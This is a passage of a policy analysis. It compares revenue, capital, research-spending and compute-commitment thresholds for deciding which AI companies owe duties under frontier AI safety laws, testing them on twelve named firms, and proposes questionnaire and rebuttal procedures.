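Casper and colleagues propose seven rules for counting the cost and compute of developing a model. The most important is to count all the technical work, including failed attempts and the development of teacher models, whose outputs help train another model. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3. Its developer reported direct costs below $6 million, but that figure left out the training of R1, which V3 had partly learned from.

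This rule is easier to apply to a company than to a model because a regulator doesn't have to decide which experiment belonged to which project. But the paper's definition of development excludes human labor, operations and hardware purchases, so a legislature that copied that definition into a research spending test would leave out researchers' salaries.

Two of the rules allow exclusions. Developers needn't count models or data that they obtained free from others. The paper suggests an exception for anything the developer itself released openly in roughly the previous six months, because a developer could otherwise publish a partly trained model, download it again and leave the earlier training out of its count. Developers could also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage safety testing. Because much safety work also makes models more useful,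 developers might be tempted to label other work as safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an auditable justification. A cap on the total excluded would limit the effect of lenient audits.

The remaining rules allow reasonable estimates, require an itemized report, call for regular updates, and set independent thresholds for cost and compute, so a laboratory that passed either one would be covered. Laboratories can trade cost for compute. For instance, paying people to write training data costs a lot but uses no compute, while generating the data with a model is cheap but uses a lot of compute. Independent thresholds are therefore harder to avoid than the combined tests in SB 53 and Anthropic's 2026 proposal.

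Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine ways to make a model more capable while keeping its counted training compute low. One is to continue training an existing model. They would count this extra training once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether the developer does it all at once or in stages. They chose 15% because a 14.4% increase should produce a statistically detectable improvement. Under this rule, the extra training by the three obscure companies would count, since the second company's share alone equals the original compute.

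A company could also train a large model privately and use it to teach a smaller one for release. Pistillo and Villalobos would cover the smaller model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if nobody outside the laboratory had ever used the teacher. They acknowledge that the problem depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models. If the law classifies companies rather than models, it should apply this rule across affiliates and partners, so that a subsidiary can't present the smaller model as its only one.

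They also suggest thresholds up to ten times lower for models that reuse or enlarge earlier ones, and would count unusually heavy computing when a model answers a question. These adjustments are based on experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. They are also less necessary for a test of a company's total compute, because chips moved from training a model to running it still count towards the total.

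## How the indicators classify actual companies

No American AI safety law uses capital raised or compute commitments to decide who owes its heavier duties, so the tests have no track record. The next best thing is to try them on real companies. The twelve chosen here fall into four groups:

- SSI, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and AMI Labs have little or no revenue.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral are established.
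- DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, a small American laboratory, have paid for their models in unusual ways.
- CoreWeave, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo and the trading firm Jane Street spend heavily with other aims.

### A definition that ignores money

Counting the tests' errors requires a definition of a frontier developer that doesn't depend on any of the tests. Here, a company qualifies if it has trained, or says it is training, a general-purpose model that ranks with the best closed models or the best open-weight ones (models whose files anyone can download). The ranking can come from outsiders or from the company itself, since a regulator can fairly hold a company to its own advertising.

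OpenAI and Anthropic clearly qualify. So does DeepSeek, which showed in 2025 that it could compete with the American leaders, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek raises $15 billion to challenge Anthropic*. Reflection qualifies by its own claims. In October 2026 it unveiled Beam, an open-weight model, and claimed results similar to those of GLM-5.2, a flagship Chinese model, on advanced reasoning tests (Bloomberg's *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026)). The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* places Beam slightly behind the top Chinese models, so Reflection's classification is the least certain of the four.

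The classification of three companies is unsettled. SSI has shown no model. Thinking Machines and Mistral both train general-purpose models, but how close those models come to the leading ones is debatable.

The other five don't qualify. CoreWeave sells computing capacity, Waymo trains models to drive cars, and Jane Street is a trading firm. AMI Labs, co-founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is working on "world models", which learn from the physical world instead of mainly from text. Prime Intellect trains general-purpose models, but INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, adapts a mid-sized model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

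### Twelve companies in November 2026

F marks figures that a company filed with a regulator, C marks figures that a company stated, and P marks figures that the press or an outside analyst reported or estimated. "Unknown" means that the company keeps the figure private. For Mistral, Prime Intellect, Waymo and Jane Street, it may also mean that nobody looked up the figure for this exercise.

| Company | Revenue | Capital raised | AI research spending | Compute commitments | Stated aim | Most capable model |
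|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | None (P) | Over $3bn, plus Nvidia's undisclosed stake (P) | Unknown | Unknown | Superintelligence (C) | None public |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown | About $2bn, plus Nvidia's undisclosed stake (P) | Unknown | At least 1 gigawatt, price undisclosed (C) | Frontier models that customers can adapt (C) | Inkling 2 Small (P, unconfirmed) |
| Reflection | Unknown | $2bn in 2025 (P) | Unknown | About $7.3bn (P) | Open-weight frontier models (C) | Beam (C) |
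| AMI Labs | None expected soon (C) | $1.03bn (C) | Unknown | Unknown | World models (C) | Unknown |
| OpenAI | $50bn a year, October rate (P) | Over $100bn (P) | About $5bn in 2024, computing only (P) | Over $42bn with two suppliers (P) | Artificial general intelligence (C) | GPT-6 Astra (C) |
| Anthropic | $4.59bn in 2025 (F) | About $105bn from its listing and private placement (F) | At least $5.93bn in half of 2026, computing only (P) | $900.9bn (F) | Advanced AI that benefits humanity (F) | Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 (C) |
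| Mistral | Unknown | €1.7bn in September 2025 alone (C) | Unknown | Unknown | General-purpose models (C) | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | About $22bn, all in 2026 (P) | Unknown | Unknown | Artificial general intelligence (P) | V4.1 Flash is a recent release (P) |
| Prime Intellect | Unknown | About $20m by early 2025 (C) | Unknown | Unknown | Open superintelligence (C) | INTELLECT-3 or later (C) |
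| CoreWeave | $5.1bn in 2025 (F) | About $1.5bn from its 2025 listing alone (F) | None on general-purpose models | Chips worth tens of billions, for customers (P) | Renting out computing (C) | None |
| Waymo | Unknown | $5.6bn in October 2024 alone (C) | None on general-purpose models | Unknown | Driverless taxis (C) | Driving models only |
| Jane Street | Over $20bn in 2024 (P) | Unknown | None known on general-purpose models | $6bn with CoreWeave (C) | Trading (C) | Trading models only |

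Only Anthropic and CoreWeave have filed figures, because both have sold shares to the public.

### Laboratories with little revenue

SSI's capital is less certain than press totals of $7 billion or $8 billion suggest. Neither SSI nor Nvidia disclosed the size of Nvidia's July investment, and a source said only that it was several billion dollars, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. SSI still passes a $1 billion threshold because it had already raised $3 billion.

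Thinking Machines Lab (2026) describes its gigawatt of Nvidia systems as support for "frontier model training". Industry executives say a gigawatt can cost around $50 billion, according to CNA's *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal*. At that price, the company would pass a $1 billion compute test if it had firmly agreed to buy 2% of the capacity. But nobody has published the minimum purchase, if any, that the company has firmly agreed to, so the result is undecided.

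Thinking Machines Lab is also still raising money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cites a report of talks to raise $5–6 billion in September, while most outlets had reported $1 billion. If DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automatically generated notice, is right, in November the company opened a round seeking $5 billion and released a model called Inkling 2 Small. None of this money counts in the table until an investor commits it.

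Reflection raised $2 billion in 2025 and has held talks about raising $2.5 billion more. Its contract with Nebius is worth over $1 billion (CNA's *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius*), enough to pass the compute test without counting its larger contract with SpaceXAI. The SpaceXAI contract also gives a rough idea of Reflection's research spending. Six payments of $150 million from July to December 2026 total $900 million, excluding the Nebius contract and salaries, though Reflection may use some of the SpaceXAI chips to serve customers.

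AMI Labs passes the capital test by 3%. Its first round raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* converts that to €884 million, so a European law with a €1 billion threshold would have excluded the company. When the round closed, AMI had no product and no research results in its own name. A few months earlier, LeCun and some of the engineers who later joined him had published a vision model that was tiny by frontier standards, with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

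### Anthropic before and after its sales took off

Anthropic would pass any of these tests today. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Only $70.7 billion of those commitments, about 8%, fell due within a year.

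The capital figure needs a correction even when it comes from a filed record. Headlines put the November listing and private placement at more than $107 billion, but the total in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) includes shares that the founders sold. They sold 23.6 million shares at $83 each, for nearly $2 billion, which leaves about $105 billion for Anthropic before fees. The company already had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

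Anthropic's earlier accounts are more useful for judging a revenue test. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Had SB 53 applied throughout 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have kept it below the $500 million threshold until that December, even though it had costs of roughly $3.4 billion and an operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024. By then it had been selling Claude, one of the best-known models, for more than a year. The $100 million threshold that Anthropic suggested in July 2025 would have covered the company all year.

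This seems to me better evidence against a revenue test than SSI is. SSI may never train a frontier model, but Anthropic already had.

OpenAI's latest revenue is less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who put it at an annual rate of $50 billion in October, while Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September. Even the lower figure is a hundred times the threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't affect OpenAI's classification.

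### DeepSeek without outside investors

DeepSeek raised nothing from outside investors until June 2026. Before then, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through High-Flyer, his Chinese hedge fund. A test based on capital raised would therefore have missed DeepSeek in May 2026, even though its model had wiped about $1 trillion off world stock markets in early 2025.

DeepSeek then raised more than $7 billion, much of it from Liang, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the other main backers (Dina 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Later in the year it raised another 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, according to Bloomberg. Its total capital raised went from zero to about $22 billion within months, without a comparable jump in what its models could do.

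A statute could try to close this gap by counting money from owners and parent companies. But a hedge fund can finance its own laboratory without a funding round, perhaps without any public record, and could provide chips it already owns instead of cash. If the law counts only outside capital, someone also has to subtract the share of the first round that Liang, the founder, contributed. Including his share is simpler and makes more sense, because his money buys the same chips as Tencent's.

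### The results of four tests

The four thresholds are revenue above $500 million and $1 billion each for capital raised, annual AI research spending and compute commitments. Revenue is for 2025, the year SB 53 would use in 2026. Following Ball and Ramakrishnan, the research test counts only spending on general-purpose models, including spending planned for the current year.

Some answers are inferences. Thinking Machines started in 2025 and Reflection unveiled Beam only this October, so neither can plausibly have had $500 million in sales last year. The same is true of Prime Intellect and of AMI Labs, which had only just started. AMI would also have to spend almost everything it has raised to pass the research test in its first year.

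| Company | Frontier developer? | Revenue | Capital | Research | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Unsettled | No | Yes | ? | ? |
| Thinking Machines | Unsettled | No | Yes | ? | ? |
| Reflection | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes |
| AMI Labs | No | No | Yes | No | ? |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Unsettled | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
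| DeepSeek | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| Prime Intellect | No | No | ? | ? | ? |
| CoreWeave | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waymo | No | ? | Yes | No | ? |
| Jane Street | No | Yes | ? | No | Yes |

A case is undecidable if either the company's figure or its status as a frontier developer is unsettled. The next table shows the number of missed firms, false alarms and undecidable cases, in that order, at the original thresholds and then with every threshold halved or doubled.

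| Test | Original lines | Half | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Capital raised | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 2, 6 |
| Research spending | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 6 | 1, 0, 5 |
| Compute commitments | 0, 2, 7 | 0, 2, 7 | 0, 2, 7 |
| Any one of the four | 0, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 4 | 0, 3, 5 |
| Any one, plus a stated general-purpose aim | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 |

The revenue test misses Reflection and wrongly includes CoreWeave and Jane Street. The capital test misses no frontier developers, but it wrongly includes AMI Labs, CoreWeave and Waymo.

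The comparison between the revenue and capital tests depends heavily on the three unsettled companies. If all three turn out to be frontier developers, the revenue test misses at least three firms instead of one, and the capital test still misses none. If none of them is, the capital test has six false alarms instead of three. The capital test is therefore the better choice for a reader who thinks SSI is probably training something dangerous, but not for one who thinks it isn't.

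The research test has no false positives, partly because its definition excludes driving and trading research. The test therefore already depends on a judgment about what a company is building. It also leaves half the sample undecided.

Moving the lines changes few classifications. Doubling the capital line to $2 billion excludes AMI Labs and leaves Reflection exactly on it. Doubling the research line almost certainly excludes Reflection, which would have to spend more in 2026 than it is known to have raised to stay above it. Most other published figures are either many times the line or close to zero. At least in this sample, a legislature would gain more from making companies disclose their figures than from debating whether the line should be $500 million or $1 billion.

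The twelve companies were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate the indicators' error rate. Several were included because they are hard to classify, and a company that nobody has heard of couldn't be included. Choosing one or two different companies would change the exact counts.

The tests also do not measure capability. SSI has raised more than $3 billion but has not released a model to the public. DeepSeek had a major effect on the industry before it took any outside money. The counts show only how well each figure identifies companies whose status is already fairly clear on other grounds.

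### Adding a stated aim

CoreWeave, Waymo and Jane Street meet the financial criteria but openly pursue other goals. All three are excluded if a company must state that it aims to build general-purpose models and also meet any one financial indicator. This rule still includes the four frontier developers, as well as SSI, Thinking Machines and Mistral, whatever their status turns out to be. Prime Intellect has the stated aim, but its current finances are unclear.

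AMI Labs is the hard case because a lawyer could argue either that its systems are general or that they are not. LeCun's approach is meant to produce systems that can reason and plan, which sounds general, but the company talks about industry, robots and cars.

The weakness of this indicator is that a company can easily change its stated aim. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would "call itself a world model to raise funding", according to Financial Express. Companies will adopt a label if it attracts investors and drop it if it attracts regulators.

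A company can disown what it puts on its website more easily than what it tells its investors. Liang repeatedly told DeepSeek's investors in May that he was pursuing artificial general intelligence (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". If a company told the regulator it was a chatbot business and told its investors it was building superintelligence, it would be misleading one of them. The law should therefore let the regulator ask for fundraising documents, and judge the company's aim from those documents and from its hiring and research.

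SSI would find it especially hard to hide its aim, because its mission statement is about building superintelligence. Its website held little more than that 223-word statement in 2025, according to JNS.

### A letter before any duties

The other combination is gentler. Passing any one financial test would oblige a company only to answer a short questionnaire, and the answers would decide whether it owed anything more. The regulator could ask:

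- whether the company has trained a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, has started to, or plans to within twelve months;
- how large its biggest training run has been, and when it took place;
- who supplies its computing, and roughly how much goes to research;
- which affiliates and partners share its chips or unpublished models.

Under the original thresholds, at least eleven of the twelve companies would receive the letter. Four of them are definitely not frontier developers. Three of those four could probably reply in an afternoon, but AMI Labs might need longer to decide what "general-purpose" means. CoreWeave's reply might be useful if it names customers that the regulator has missed.

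A small office could probably read every reply, even with established developers and chip buyers included. The Economist's 29 research-first laboratories had raised $23 billion in total, so at most 22 of them can each have raised over $1 billion.

A questionnaire works only if companies answer it truthfully. The law could presume that a company is covered if it doesn't reply within, say, thirty days. A false answer should carry a fixed fine. A company would also have to update its reply before starting a training run it had said it wasn't planning.

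### What the errors cost

Nobody has good figures for the cost of these errors, so the ones here are invented for illustration. If answering the letter costs a company $25,000 in staff and legal time, wrongly including AMI Labs, CoreWeave, Waymo and Jane Street would cost the four companies $100,000 in total. If the full duties of a law like SB 53 cost a company $2 million a year, wrongly imposing them on the same four would cost $8 million a year.

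Even $2 million is about 0.2% of what AMI has raised. Slower releases, lost management time and the risk of leaking a commercial secret may do more harm to a young laboratory. False alarms also harm the public by delaying research and taking up inspectors' time on companies such as a robotaxi company.

A missed firm avoids the compliance costs that its covered competitors bear. However, its staff may have no anonymous way to report a danger, and the public loses any early view of what the company is training or using internally. On the invented figures, imposing full duties on all four false alarms would be worthwhile if the wider test reduced the yearly chance of one incident costing $1 billion, SB 53's damage threshold, by more than 0.8 percentage points. For the letter, a reduction of more than 0.01 points, or one in ten thousand, would be enough. No one knows whether covering a company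 like SSI would reduce the risk by either amount.

### How a company could rebut its classification

A company that a financial test has wrongly classified needs an easy way to get the classification reversed. The EU's AI Act offers a precedent. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can present evidence that the model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

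Evidence that a company has been misclassified should address the reason for the error. CoreWeave could show customer contracts and confirm that it trains no models. Waymo could describe what its models do. AMI could give the size of its largest training run and its plans for the next year, without settling what counts as a world model. A laboratory that raised $1 billion years ago and has spent it could show its bank balance and remaining compute contracts.

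The company should have to supply this evidence, because only it has the records. In return, the regulator should keep the records confidential and answer within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days. During that period the company might have to give notice of a large training run but not write a safety framework. A successful rebuttal should last a year, or until the company's plans change.

Low revenue shouldn't be grounds for a successful appeal, because that would reintroduce the revenue test. A weak model shouldn't be enough either if the company plans a much larger training run. For example, Reflection could argue that Beam trails the best Chinese models, but CNA reports that its co-founder said in July that the Nebius contract would help the company "build and train frontier AI models at scale".

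SSI would have the most trouble contesting its classification. It has no product whose limits it can demonstrate, so its best evidence would be its suppliers' usage records, showing many small experiments and no single enormous job. SSI asks job candidates to put their phones in a signal-blocking cage before an interview, according to JNS, so it might prefer accepting the classification to disclosing those records.
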